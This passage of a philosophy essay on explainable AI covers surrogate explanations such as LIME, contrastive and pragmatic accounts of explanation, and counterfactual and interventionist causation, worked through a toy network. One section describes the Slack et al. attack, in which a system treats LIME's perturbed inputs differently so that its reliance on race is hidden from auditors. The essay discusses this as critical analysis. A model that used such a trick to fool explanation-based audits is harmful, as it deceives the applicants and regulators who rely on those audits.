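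I think the second and third benefits conflict. A LIME explanation might give a feature a value of zero because the feature made no difference, or because the method ignored the difference it made. The reader sees the same zero in both cases. Fleisher says that flagging works because any competent user will notice that the value is flagrantly false. Physicists know that real molecules interact, so they won't take the ideal gas law literally on this point. But a loan applicant who sees a zero for their postcode will probably believe that it had no influence.

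Fleisher also considers the more basic question of how we can know that anything we learn from the surrogate is true of the network if we don't understand the network itself. He replies that we are in roughly the same position in science, since we can understand bat evolution or climate change only through models. We trust those models when they fit the data and make good predictions, and he says we should judge surrogates by the same standards.

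This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that surrogates can never work. But the comparison should also make us demand more of surrogates, because developers can run a network on as many new inputs as they like and see whether the surrogate still agrees, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of bats. Philosophers of science disagree about whether scientists need to be able to remove an idealization to justify using it. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) uses examples from physics to argue for a broader view of what can count as a check. Developers of neural networks need this leniency less, because many of the checks are easy to run.

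Fleisher agrees with Rudin that people have strong reason to use interpretable models when these models are about as accurate as black boxes. He adds that many developers think deep networks have a significant advantage in tasks such as translation and image recognition. So his defence of surrogates applies only to cases where giving up the black box would greatly reduce accuracy or efficiency.

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) accept that simplified models are useful for teaching trained professionals to predict what a system will decide and how it might break. But they compare such a model to a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, and think that giving people one makes things harder than necessary. Fleisher reads them as doubting that most of these methods can provide understanding, because the methods resemble scientific models. He replies that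 Strevens, Elgin and Potochnik have shown how scientific models provide understanding.

That reply is right about models in general, but it doesn't help people who don't know where the model fails. Sullivan makes this point about the ideal gas law, which succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where the idealizations are. If nobody states the limits of a LIME explanation, an applicant may assume that it covers changes far larger than any the method tested. For example, someone who reads that debt had no influence on their refusal might take on a large new debt before applying again, and the network might then refuse them because of it.

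### Surrogates that hide what matters

Sullivan thinks Fleisher shows that LIME is meant to provide the right kind of idealization, but not that it does. She turns Strevens's standard into tests that a surrogate could pass or fail.

The first test, which she calls *map*, requires the surrogate to give the same output as the original model for every input. "The output is x1" fails, since it gives 3 for (3, 7). The second, *elimination*, requires that we can remove the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant and still get the same decision from the original model. On the input (7, 3), the claim passes if we remove x2 by setting it to 0, because the network still outputs 7. On (3, 7) it fails, because the output drops to 3. (A network needs some number for every input, so removing a feature means choosing a substitute. If we had replaced x2 with 9 in the first case, the output would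 have been 9.)

Her third option, *prob*, relaxes either test by requiring a surrogate to pass only with some minimum probability. If both inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, "the output is x1" passes *map* half the time. Sullivan suggests that even 80% may be too low for us to say that the surrogate has captured the causes of a decision, though a weaker standard may be fine for finding bugs.

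Actual surrogates have trouble with these tests. Sullivan cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2019) in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black-box model, and LIME often scored lower. If a bank used a surrogate with 85% agreement to explain 10,000 decisions, the surrogate's decision would differ from the bank's in about 1,500 cases, so its explanations in those cases would be for decisions the bank never made.

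High agreement between a surrogate and a model isn't enough either, because someone can arrange it while hiding what the model does. Slack and colleagues (2020) attacked LIME and SHAP, a similar method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features. According to Sullivan, their attack produced explanations that hid the feature that mattered most to the classifier.

The altered copies make this kind of deception possible. Suppose a bank's system decides real applications by race. Its developers also add a rule that detects artificial-looking applications, such as one from a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and decides those by income alone. If nearly all of LIME's copies look artificial, LIME will report that income mattered and race didn't. The surrogate will match the system's decisions on nearly all the copies, so it will appear faithful. An auditor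 could expose the trick by comparing the surrogate with the system on real applications, unless income and race were so closely correlated among the applicants that both rules gave the same decisions.

Potochnik allows an explanation to falsify real difference-makers, but which ones it may falsify depends on its purpose. If an applicant wants to know whether the bank discriminated, an explanation that leaves out race fails, however well it describes the effect of income. The bank could not defend the omission by saying that race was incidental to the pattern it wanted to show.

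Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly tested *elimination*, but she took the success of such attacks as a sign that these methods don't reliably satisfy it. Fleisher largely accepts this. He acknowledges the attacks and adds that LIME and SHAP can pick out different features as the most important for the same decision. He concedes that successful uses may be rare now, and claims only that they are possible in principle.

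### When an approximation explains

An approximate explanation of a network should come with a range of inputs and an error within that range, and whatever it leaves out or distorts shouldn't matter to the question. Someone also needs to have checked that all this holds. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses how people might understand the world with the help of neural networks, but its conditions for understanding are useful here too. They allow an explanation to be highly idealized, but they require people to have some justification for accepting it. For a surrogate, the justification should include tests on the kinds of input that people care about, as well as on artificial copies.

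An approximation that meets these conditions can be better than an exact account. Suppose a factory uses the small network to combine readings from two sensors, the first always between 5 and 10 and the second always between 0 and 5. The output rises from 7 to 8, and the operator asks why. If told that the first sensor's reading went up and that the output in this range is the same as that reading, the operator knows which sensor to look at and that the other one can't be responsible. An exact account of the hidden units would also be correct, but the operator would have to work out from it that the second sensor was irrelevant.

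Now suppose an engineer asks whether it would be safe to replace the second sensor with one that reads up to 12. "The output is just the first reading" would be a bad answer, even though the network hasn't changed, because the engineer is asking about inputs outside the range where that explanation holds.

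## How can an explanation depend on context without being arbitrary?

The factory operator and the engineer needed different explanations of the same network, as different listeners often do. But if a good explanation depends on who is asking and why, someone could defend almost any answer by saying that it suits some audience. Philosophers of science have argued about this problem since the 1980s, and it becomes easier once we separate two ways an explanation can depend on context.

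### Causes that operate and causes worth citing

Which causes operate can depend on the circumstances. Striking a match lights it in air but not in a vacuum. In the small network, a small increase in x1 changes the output for the input (7, 3), but a small increase in x2 doesn't. For (3, 7), the reverse is true. This dependence doesn't involve anyone's interests. Formal definitions of causation often include it. In *Explanations for Occluded Images*, for example, something is an actual cause only relative to a causal model and a "context", which there means the values of the variables. (Other formal definitions make explanation relative to what someone already knows.) The parts of a large network that matter for a task may also differ from one set of inputs to another.

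The causes worth citing can depend on the question, the audience and the purpose. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson gave the example of a death on the road. A doctor might give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as negligent driving, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a town planner as the tall shrubs at the bend. All of these may have contributed to the death, and the planner can recommend cutting the shrubs without denying that there was a haemorrhage.

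People can easily confuse the two kinds of dependence, because "x2 doesn't matter" could express either. It could mean that x2 has no effect on the output near (7, 3), which we can check by changing x2 and running the network again. It could also mean that x2 is irrelevant to the person's question, in which case we have to find out what they wanted to know.

### Why 7 rather than 3, and why 7 rather than 9?

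In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact to explain. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. The relevance relation is the kind of connection that an answer must have to the topic and its alternatives. One of his examples is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The answer depends on whether the questioner wants to know why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone.

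Peter Lipton added that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. The standard example is paresis, a disease that affects only people with untreated syphilis, and only a few of them. If Jones has paresis and Smith never had syphilis, Jones's syphilis explains why he rather than Smith got paresis. It doesn't explain why Jones rather than Doe got paresis if Doe had syphilis too.

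In the small network, suppose we keep x1 at 7 and let x2 vary. As long as x2 is at or below 7, it cancels out:

Z = ½ ((7 − x2) + 0 + (7 + x2)) = 7

Once x2 is above 7, the output follows it:

Z = ½ (0 + (x2 − 7) + (7 + x2)) = x2

Now suppose someone asks why the output for (7, 3) was 7 rather than 3. Lowering x1 to 3 or less would have given 3, but changing x2 alone would not, because the output can't fall below 7 while x1 is 7. So the answer is that x1 was 7 rather than 3 or less. The value of x2 isn't part of that difference, but it does determine how far the output would have fallen. If x2 had been 5, lowering x1 to 3 would have given 5.

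If they ask why the output was 7 rather than 9, the answer is that neither input was 9. Raising either one to 9 would have made the output 9. The low value of x2 is now part of the explanation, even though small changes to x2 still don't affect the output. Whether "the second input made no difference" is a good answer therefore depends on which question was asked, even though the network and its input are the same for both.

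The contrast doesn't always settle everything, as the hidden units show.

| Input | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3), the actual input | 4 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| (9, 3) | 6 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| (7, 9) | 0 | 2 | 16 | 9 |

Y1 would have been higher if the output had been 9 because x1 was 9, and lower if the output had been 9 because x2 was 9. So someone who wants to know what the hidden units contributed to "7 rather than 9" has to say which input they imagine changing. This might be obvious in the factory, for instance if the first sensor can't read above 8. Vallverdú's account lacked a rule for choosing comparisons, and a contrast together with a statement of what could have been different provides most of that rule.

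### What different people ask about the same system

Different people ask different questions about a real system. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the idea that a system is opaque only relative to some person, because opacity means that the person doesn't know what they would need to cite in an explanation. His example is software that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank teller who types in an applicant's details has to know what kind of value goes in each field and which output to pass on. An engineer who maintains the system has to identify the internal variables between input and output, and be able to change them. A regulator wants to know whether the system complies with discrimination law.

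Zednik sorts their questions into what, why, how and where, following the neuroscientist David Marr's account of how to explain information-processing systems. "What" questions are about how the system maps inputs to outputs, which is what an operator needs to know. "How" questions are about the steps in between, and "where" questions are about the physical parts that carry out the program. "Why" questions have a special meaning here, which *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) summarises using the loan applicant, who needs to know which correlations in the environment make the output a reliable guide to a decision. Even a perfect causal account of the hidden layers wouldn't answer that question, because it is about borrowers as well as the network.

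Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, proposes four types of explanation.

| Type | What it is for | Example from the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Finding what inside the model led to a particular output | The output was 7 because the first reading was 7 |
| Expectation | Finding regularities in the model's behaviour | For positive readings, the output is never below either one |
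| Explication | Making an output understandable to a particular person | Telling the operator which sensor to look at |
| Role | Judging whether the model suits its job | Deciding whether the factory should act on the larger reading at all |

Yao compares diagnostic explanations to an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder may show what the plane did before it crashed, but investigators also look at the pilots, the maintenance crew and the rules they worked under. The comparison is fair, although "role explanation" uses the word "explanation" loosely. Whether the factory should use the larger reading is a question about justification, which can be answered without saying what caused any output.

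Yao's pluralism has limits, because the types of explanation depend on one another. An explication has to match the mechanisms that produced the output, so it depends on an accurate diagnosis. Yao points out that we can judge whether an explanation is true separately from whether it helps anyone understand. An explanation that names the wrong sensor is false, even if it helps the operator understand why the reading rose.

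### Explanatory Pragmatism

Nyrup and Robinson wanted a single definition to cover all this variety. They treat explaining as an act of communication that aims at understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw inferences. Someone who has memorised a textbook about computers, but can't work out that a machine stopped because its hard disk broke, doesn't understand computers. On their account, a good explanation gives an audience information that would let it draw the inferences it needs for the purposes at hand, under the right circumstances, such as when the audience is paying attention.

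To judge whether a system is explainable, one must first know who the audience is, what the purpose is, which inferences the audience has to draw, what information would let it draw them, and who will supply that information. Nyrup and Robinson think there is no fact about whether one system is more explainable than another until someone has specified an audience and a purpose.

Whether an explanation is good depends on the purposes of the people discussing it, which may differ from those of its audience. When Mo's fridge breaks and he says that Jill understands fridges, he is right if she can repair it, even if she doesn't want to. Likewise, a regulator can insist that a bank's explanations allow applicants to detect discrimination, even if most applicants only want to know how to get the loan. The account is therefore less subjective than it first sounds, because satisfying the audience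 doesn't make an explanation good.

Their main case is a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within 12 months. A team at a military hospital in Beijing built it from brain scans and a few clinical details. It was 88% accurate on patients from outside the original dataset, and it correctly predicted the recovery of seven out of eight patients whom doctors had scored below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support. The model is only a linear function of nine features, and its makers called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson consider three uses:

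- **Further research.** Neuroscientists can read off which features matter and compare them with earlier findings. For them the model is highly explainable.
- **Use in a new hospital.** A doctor has to infer whether the model will still work for a different population. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect the brain activity it relies on, and neuroscientists don't know enough about this to say whether the predictions would hold. For this purpose the model is only partly explainable.
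- **Treating a patient.** Suppose a blood test for some enzyme also predicts recovery. If the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the model measures, a positive test adds little to a positive prediction. If it comes from a separate process, it may add a lot. Doctors who don't know which is true can't tell how to combine the two.

The model's formula is equally simple in all three cases, but the doctors lack knowledge about brains, which studying the model's internals would not provide. Explainability in this sense is therefore broader than causal explanation of an output, and Nyrup and Robinson say explicitly that the useful information need not be an explanation of the system itself. More information may not be the best remedy. For example, one hospital with a model for detecting sepsis trained two nurses to monitor it and translate its outputs for the medical staff.

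They also give an invented example to show that a causal claim can be true without being useful. A system predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, and activity in a certain group of pixels makes it predict a jam. This is true in all three versions of the example, but a traffic planner can do much with it in only one. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the planner learns nothing from it. If they show the turn-off onto a road that leads to the junction, the planner can see why the system works and can guess that roadworks might disrupt it. If they show a car park in another part of the city, the planner knows what the pixels depict but not why they help.

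*Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) revises the account. In the 2022 definition, an explainer conveys information to an audience. The new version treats explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer. It draws on Activity Theory, which studies what people do in terms of their goals, their tools and the community around them. The paper applies this view to methods that score input features, to interface design, and to school lessons about AI. On this view, the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness (how well the explanation matches what the network computes).

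The revision develops the original's idea that clinicians would discover what else they needed to know as they gained experience with a model. It makes explanations harder to grade, because the same text can work well in one conversation and badly in another. But faithfulness remains one of the criteria, so a false account of a network is still false even when the conversation goes well.

### Understanding instead of explanation

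In *Axe the X in XAI* (the X stands for "explainable"), Páez would rather stop talking about explanation altogether. He is replying to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argued in 2021 that four standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to deep networks just as they apply to natural phenomena, however complex the network. Páez thinks their argument fails because scientific explanations have to be true, and nobody can give a true one for a network's prediction. He calls causal talk about networks "purely analogical", since a network passes on numbers rather than physical quantities. He adds that nobody can verify what the hidden layers contain, because many different settings of the weights would give equally accurate networks.

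Neither argument is convincing. Páez accepts that the hardware involves real causes but says that we couldn't match them to the operations in the hidden layers. Yet anyone who overwrites a stored activation relies on such a match. And although many networks would perform equally well, we can still read the weights of the one we have. Someone who saw only the outputs couldn't tell whether a factory was using the network with three hidden units or the simpler one with two, but anyone who opened the file could. The argument from equally good networks does apply to outsiders dealing with a company's secret model.

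His positive case for understanding is better. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, he gave three reasons for shifting the focus to understanding. Understanding can rest partly on falsehoods, such as idealizations, whereas an explanation in the traditional sense can't. The doctors and parole officers who use these models won't become computer scientists, so any help they get has to suit their background and interests. And trust requires a decision to act on an output, which depends on people's goals, resources and attitude to risk, so even a clear explanation of a reliable model doesn't guarantee trust.

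Páez thinks people show their understanding by what they can do. A student who can say that carbon dioxide causes global warming may still not understand why it does. Understanding something partly means being able to tell what would happen if things were different, and psychologists can test for that. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, participants had to identify the factor that decided a system's advice and then predict its advice in new situations. Showing them the system's rules improved their performance on the first task but not the second. Without the second task, the experimenters might have concluded that the participants understood the system fairly well.

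Páez concludes that a surrogate model must be "causal enough" for its users to understand how the parts depend on one another, and that context determines how much causal detail this requires. A scientist might need a detailed map of causes, while someone else might need only a small decision tree. He leaves open what such models should look like.

This still depends on causal explanation more than the title suggests. To mark a participant's prediction right or wrong, the experimenter has to know what the system does when the situation changes, which is a causal fact about the system. The surrogate may be partly false, but the predictions people make with it have to be correct. If a causal explanation may contain errors as long as they are stated, Páez has little reason to avoid the word "explanation".

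### Can anything explain anything?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made the classic objection to context-relative accounts in a 1987 paper about van Fraassen. Van Fraassen requires an answer to stand in the relevance relation to the topic, but he doesn't limit what that relation can be. Kitcher and Salmon argued that we can therefore choose a relation that connects any two truths, so that one explains the other. Their example was an astrologer's explanation of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. If the relevance relation is astral influence, a true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth can count as an answer.

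We can do the same with the network. Suppose someone asks why it gave 7 rather than 3, and we reply that it was Tuesday. If the relevance relation is "happened on the same day as", the reply is true and relevant. Van Fraassen also had standards for ranking answers, including how strongly an answer favours the topic over its alternatives. But Kitcher and Salmon thought his theory still needed an account of which relevance relations are genuine. Páez agrees that van Fraassen's theory lacks objectivity.

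Nyrup and Robinson adapt the astrology example to the coma patients. Suppose the model predicts that a patient won't recover, the relatives ask why, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. If they believe in astrology, an astrological answer could be a good explanation in that context. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and then astrology doesn't help. They compare "good explanation" to "tall". A height of 180 cm is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but given a standard, whether someone meets it is objective. They also think we can criticise the purpose itself, since giving relatives only a comforting story is paternalistic and perhaps manipulative.

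This is a reasonable defence of a theory about communication, but it concedes too much if the relatives wanted to know what caused the prediction. The position of the stars isn't an input to the model, so changing it wouldn't have changed the output. Citing the stars may comfort the relatives, but it doesn't causally explain the prediction in any context.

The better reply to Kitcher and Salmon is to restrict the relevance relation so that an answer must cite something that produced the outcome or made a difference to it. Context can still determine which outcome we ask about, what we compare it with, how much detail we give and how much error we tolerate, but it only selects among causal facts and doesn't create them. "Because it was Tuesday" fails, since running the network on (7, 3) on a Wednesday also gives 7. "Because x1 was 7" and "because neither input was 9" both pass, but they answer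 different questions.

This doesn't remove every kind of arbitrariness, because someone still has to choose the question. A bank could answer an applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me rather than my neighbour?" by explaining why it refused her rather than someone with twice her income. The answer could be entirely true and still hide the fact that the neighbour had the same income and a different postcode. The bank's fault is that it changed the contrast, and the applicant can object to that without disputing any of its causal claims. What a bank owes its applicants is an ethical and legal question, and Nyrup and Robinson are right that people should argue about it openly rather than hide it inside a definition of explanation.

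Some researchers would reject the idea that an explanation selects from facts that already exist. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) suggest that explanations may emerge from the interaction of the model, its interpreters, the datasets, the tools and the social setting, rather than reside in the model. This is plausible if an explanation is a piece of communication, because a conversation doesn't exist until people start talking. But it doesn't follow that the facts it gives about the network also emerge from the conversation. For example, the output for (7, 3) would have been 3 if x1 had been 3, whether or not anybody had asked for an explanation.

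Vallverdú could accept much of this. His conclusion is headed "Causal Evidence is not a Result, But a Process", and people do gather and judge evidence from a particular position and for particular purposes. He departs from the selection view by making how we assess counterfactuals depend on an accepted paradigm. Suppose one group of engineers at the factory says the second sensor made no difference to the output, and another says it did. If causal claims are true only for a community, each group is right for itself and neither can correct the other. On the selection view, they should first check whether they are asking the same question. If one group meant "rather than 3" and the other "rather than 9", both are right and they don't disagree. If both meant "rather than 3", they can run the network with different second readings, and the group that said the second sensor mattered will find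 it was wrong.

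## What do counterfactual and interventionist accounts explain, and where do they mislead?

The two groups of engineers can settle their disagreement by changing a sensor reading and running the network again. This method assumes that without the cause, things would have gone differently. The two main philosophical versions of this idea are David Lewis's, which defines causation through counterfactuals, and James Woodward's, which defines it through interventions. Most experiments on the insides of neural networks depend on one of these definitions, and some go wrong because the people running them forget its limits.

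### Lewis and counterfactual dependence

In 1973, Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred if C had occurred, and E would not have occurred if C had not occurred. When both events actually occurred, only the second condition needs checking. For example, a window broke because someone threw a baseball at it if the window would not have broken without the throw.

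Some counterfactual dependence isn't causal. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) gives the example of a diamond, which would not be hard if its molecules were not in a tight lattice. The lattice doesn't cause the hardness, because being hard partly consists in having that lattice. Lewis excluded such cases by requiring cause and effect to be distinct events.

Causation can also occur without dependence, for instance when a backup cause would have produced the effect anyway. Lewis therefore counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E, even if E doesn't depend on C directly. In 2000 he widened the account again, so that a cause could influence how or when the effect happens as well as whether it does. Baron reports that philosophers generally still think the theory fails, because even the counterfactuals that meet Lewis's restrictions don't guarantee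 causation.

### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

Woodward defines X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probability of its values) while all the other variables in the set stay fixed at some value.

Everything then depends on what counts as an intervention. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, quotes Woodward's four conditions. If I is whatever does the changing, they are roughly these:

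1. I causes X.
2. I works as a switch, so that for some of its values X stops depending on its usual causes.
3. I affects Y only by way of X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route not going through X.

In the small network, an engineer who overwrites Y1 with 0 meets all four conditions. Lowering Y1 by changing the input from (7, 3) to (3, 3) violates the third, because x1 also affects the output through Y3. Overwriting Y1 only on days when both sensor readings are low could violate the fourth. The output would be lower on those days partly because of the readings, so she would overestimate Y1's effect.

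Interventionists define direct causation relative to a set of variables. In the model that leaves out the hidden units, x1 is a direct cause of the output. In the full model it isn't, because changing x1 doesn't affect the output once Y1, Y2 and Y3 are fixed. Both statements are correct, so an interventionist has to specify the variables before saying what directly causes what.

### What if things had been different?

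Woodward thinks that explaining something takes more than naming its cause. To explain why Y had a certain value, we need a generalization that links changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement of the value X actually had. Both must be true "or approximately so". The generalization must give the right value of Y in the actual case and under at least one intervention that would have changed Y, so that we can use the explanation to answer at least one question about what would have happened if things had been different.

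For the input (7, 3), "the output is x1" is enough to explain the output, since it correctly implies that the output would have been 8 if x1 had been 8. "The output is always 7" is correct for the actual input but wrong whenever the output changes, so it does not explain the output.

A generalization is invariant under a change if it still holds after the change. When x1 is 7, "the output is x1" is invariant under changes to x2 that keep x2 at or below 7. "The output is the larger input" is invariant under any change that keeps both inputs positive. This second generalization lets us answer more what-if questions, which makes it the deeper explanation on the account Woodward developed with Christopher Hitchcock.

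Buijsman applies all this to AI. Let b be the network and G the generalization. G explains the output for an input X₁ if

G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε

where ε is the largest error we are prepared to accept, and if there is at least one other input X₂ for which G is equally accurate and the network's output is different.

This definition has a small loophole. If ε is 0.5, "the output is always 7" passes, because for (7.3, 3) the network gives 7.3, which differs from 7 but is within 0.5 of it. We can close the loophole by requiring the two outputs to differ by more than 2ε, so that no constant answer can be accurate for both. In general, the error allowed in an approximate explanation should be smaller than the difference it is meant to explain.

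### The pigeon and the right amount of detail

Some true explanations are too specific. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. Saying that it pecked because the card was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a crimson one. It is better to say that it pecked because the card was red, since it would have pecked at either card. This explanation meets the requirement philosophers call proportionality, that a cause should include enough to bring about the effect and no more.

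"The hidden units held 4, 0 and 10" is too specific, like "scarlet". For the input (7, 5) the hidden units hold 2, 0 and 12, and the output is still 7. "x1 was 7 and x2 was no higher" covers both inputs. So interventionists have their own reason, unrelated to people's limited memory, to prefer the coarser description. Even someone who could keep billions of activations in mind would learn from it that the exact values didn't matter.

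An explanation can be too abstract. Laura Franklin-Hall objected that if the most abstract description were always best, we could say the pigeon pecked because it met "something stimulating", defined as a red card, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to its cerebellum. This covers every case in which the pigeon pecks, but it is a worse explanation than "red". Buijsman adopts Thomas Blanchard's reply, which is to leave out alternatives that are irrelevant to the case. Once the card is red, adding food changes nothing, so food doesn't belong in the explanation. The rule doesn't require us to narrow "red" to "scarlet", because the shades of red exclude one another, so we can't vary crimson while keeping the card scarlet.

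For a neural network, the choice of explanation may also depend on what someone wants to know. "The larger reading was 7" is more abstract than "the first reading was 7 and the second was no higher", and it suits an engineer who wants to understand the pattern. An operator given the more abstract explanation still wouldn't know which sensor to look at.

Buijsman also thinks the best generalizations are broad enough to apply to more than one algorithm. One image classifier identified tench, a fish, partly by detecting fingers, because anglers often pose for photos holding their catch. An irrelevant feature was correlated with the correct label in the training data, so relying on it was the easiest way to be accurate. The same explanation works for a hiring system that rejects women who apply for engineering jobs.

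He allows that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger and somewhat more accurate one. This seems right, but he doesn't say how much accuracy to give up for more breadth, or which other algorithms are relevant. The tench explanation is mostly about how the network came to rely on fingers. Someone who wants to know what the network did with one particular photograph will need a narrower explanation.

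### Counterfactuals for a refused loan

The best-known use of counterfactuals in AI requires much less from an explanation. In 2018, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people affected by a decision that the model gave a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have given another score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. They wanted to help people understand the decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what to change next time.

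Many counterfactuals are true of any decision, so the method looks for a close one. If x is the actual input, f the model and y′ the output the person wanted, it searches for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the method raises λ to increase this penalty. The second term measures the distance from the actual input by dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies in the data, then adding up the results.

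Suppose someone wanted the small network to output 9 instead of 7 for (7, 3). Raising either x1 by 2 or x2 by 6 would do it. If both inputs vary equally, the method reports x1. If x2 typically varies four times as much as x1, the distances become 2 and 1.5 in units of x1's typical variation, and the method reports x2. The network is the same in both cases, and both counterfactuals are true.

Chou and colleagues argued in 2022 that it was unclear whether such counterfactuals tell people about causes, because nobody had systematically checked them against an account of causation such as Woodward's. Baron responded that they do provide causal information, but can't be relied on to provide all of it.

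Baron gives the example of Sara, whose bank refuses her a loan. The bank tells her that the model would have approved it if she had had 4,000 more in income, 4,000 more in savings, or a different age. The list doesn't mention her suburb, but as in the small network, a cause can be left out merely because it would have had to change more than the others to alter the result. The list is helpful if Sara wants to know how to get a loan next year. But if she wants to contest the decision because she suspects the bank of discriminating against her suburb, she needs to know all the causes, and Baron recommends adding an interventionist analysis to find them. He now leads a project to develop interventionist explanations, described in the University of Melbourne's *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

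The list also describes the model rather than Sara's life. If she earned more, she would probably save more too, but the counterfactual keeps her savings fixed. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) find in *From What Ifs to Insights* that researchers in causal inference and explainable AI share the core idea of a counterfactual but use and interpret it differently.

Another criticism is that single counterfactual cases don't explain much. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation also needs the causal equation that supports them, and Buijsman agrees. Suppose a baseball broke a window. If the Earth had been much heavier, the ball would have dropped before reaching the window and not broken it, but knowing this doesn't help anyone who doesn't know about gravity. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" seems to explain more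 only because we fill in the rule ourselves, and with a neural network we may fill in the wrong one. Buijsman makes a similar criticism of LORE, a tool that produces rules. Its rules might show that a bank refuses an applicant with an income of 800 and would accept her above 900, but not what happens in between.

There is some evidence for his view. In the experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, rules helped people find the deciding factor, while example cases didn't help them find it or predict the system's advice. However, the rules were themselves counterfactuals. According to one, the system would have advised a normal dose of insulin if the patient had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. This rule may have helped because it covers a range of cases, but the experiment doesn't cleanly separate rules from counterfactuals.

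### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers with access to a network's internals can change its activations as well as its inputs. Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that intervening on activations gives a degree of control that neuroscientists can't currently achieve with brains. An experimenter can set a single activation to an exact value, whereas a drug or an electrode is much less precise.

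Millière and Buckner think the main benefit of interventions is that they can separate information a network contains from information it uses. A common way to look for information is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word.

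The small network shows the difference exactly. For any positive inputs,

x2 = ½ (Y3 + Y2 − Y1)

so a simple probe can always recover x2 from the hidden units. For (7, 3) it gives ½ (10 + 0 − 4) = 3. Now suppose we set the hidden units to the values they would have if x2 were 4, which are 3, 0 and 11. The probe now reads 4, but the output is still 7. The information about x2 is there, and changing it slightly makes no difference.

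One of their case studies is Othello-GPT, a network of the same general type as GPT models that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on the board game Othello. The experiment went like this:

1. Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, but it learned to suggest legal moves with high accuracy.
2. They trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. The probes succeeded, so the information was present.
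3. They altered the activations to match a different board.
4. They looked at the network's next move. Its predictions changed to suit the altered board, so it was using the information.

In a follow-up, Nanda and colleagues found that Li and colleagues had chosen awkward variables by classifying each square as black, white or empty, which required non-linear probes. Nanda and colleagues instead classified each square as belonging to the current player, the opponent or nobody. Linear probes could then recover the board from the network's activations, and simple arithmetic on those activations was enough to change the network's moves.

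Millière and Buckner call this tentative evidence from a toy domain, and they don't assume that large language models represent the world in the same way. They also want to rule out the possibility that an intervention changes the output only because it puts the network in an unfamiliar state. An experimenter can easily create such a state in the small network. Setting Y3 to 0 while Y1 stays at 4 gives a combination that no positive inputs could produce, because the sum of two positive numbers is always greater than their difference. The output of 2 correctly answers a what-if question, but the situation it describes would never occur in the factory.

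### When each of two causes is enough

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers take the counterfactual theory for granted and so make two kinds of mistake. The first involves overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the effect. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle, so a simple counterfactual test implies that neither rock broke it.

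The same thing happens in the small network with the input (7, 7). If we lower only x1 or only x2 to 3, the output stays at 7, so someone who tested one input at a time might conclude that neither mattered. But if we lower both to 3, the output drops to 3.

Mueller also describes preemption, in which one cause acts and a backup would have taken over without it. Researchers have found components of language models that do this when they disable other components. The small network does something similar when x1 drops from 7 to 3:

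| Input | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 0 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| (3, 7) | 0 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Y3 falls by 4, and Y2 rises from 0 to 4, which makes up the loss. A researcher who ran the network on (7, 7) and switched off one hidden unit at a time would never discover Y2, because it is already at 0.

To address this, Mueller proposes switching components on as well as off. If the researcher sets Y2 to 4 on the input (7, 7), the output rises to 9, and she knows Y2 can affect it. He also recommends more varied data, since two components that do the same job on one kind of text may behave differently on another. Testing components in combination would be more thorough, but it quickly becomes impossible, since 100 components form 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ possible sets. He suggests searching for sets by building them up step by step, and practicing on small networks with overdetermination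 built in.

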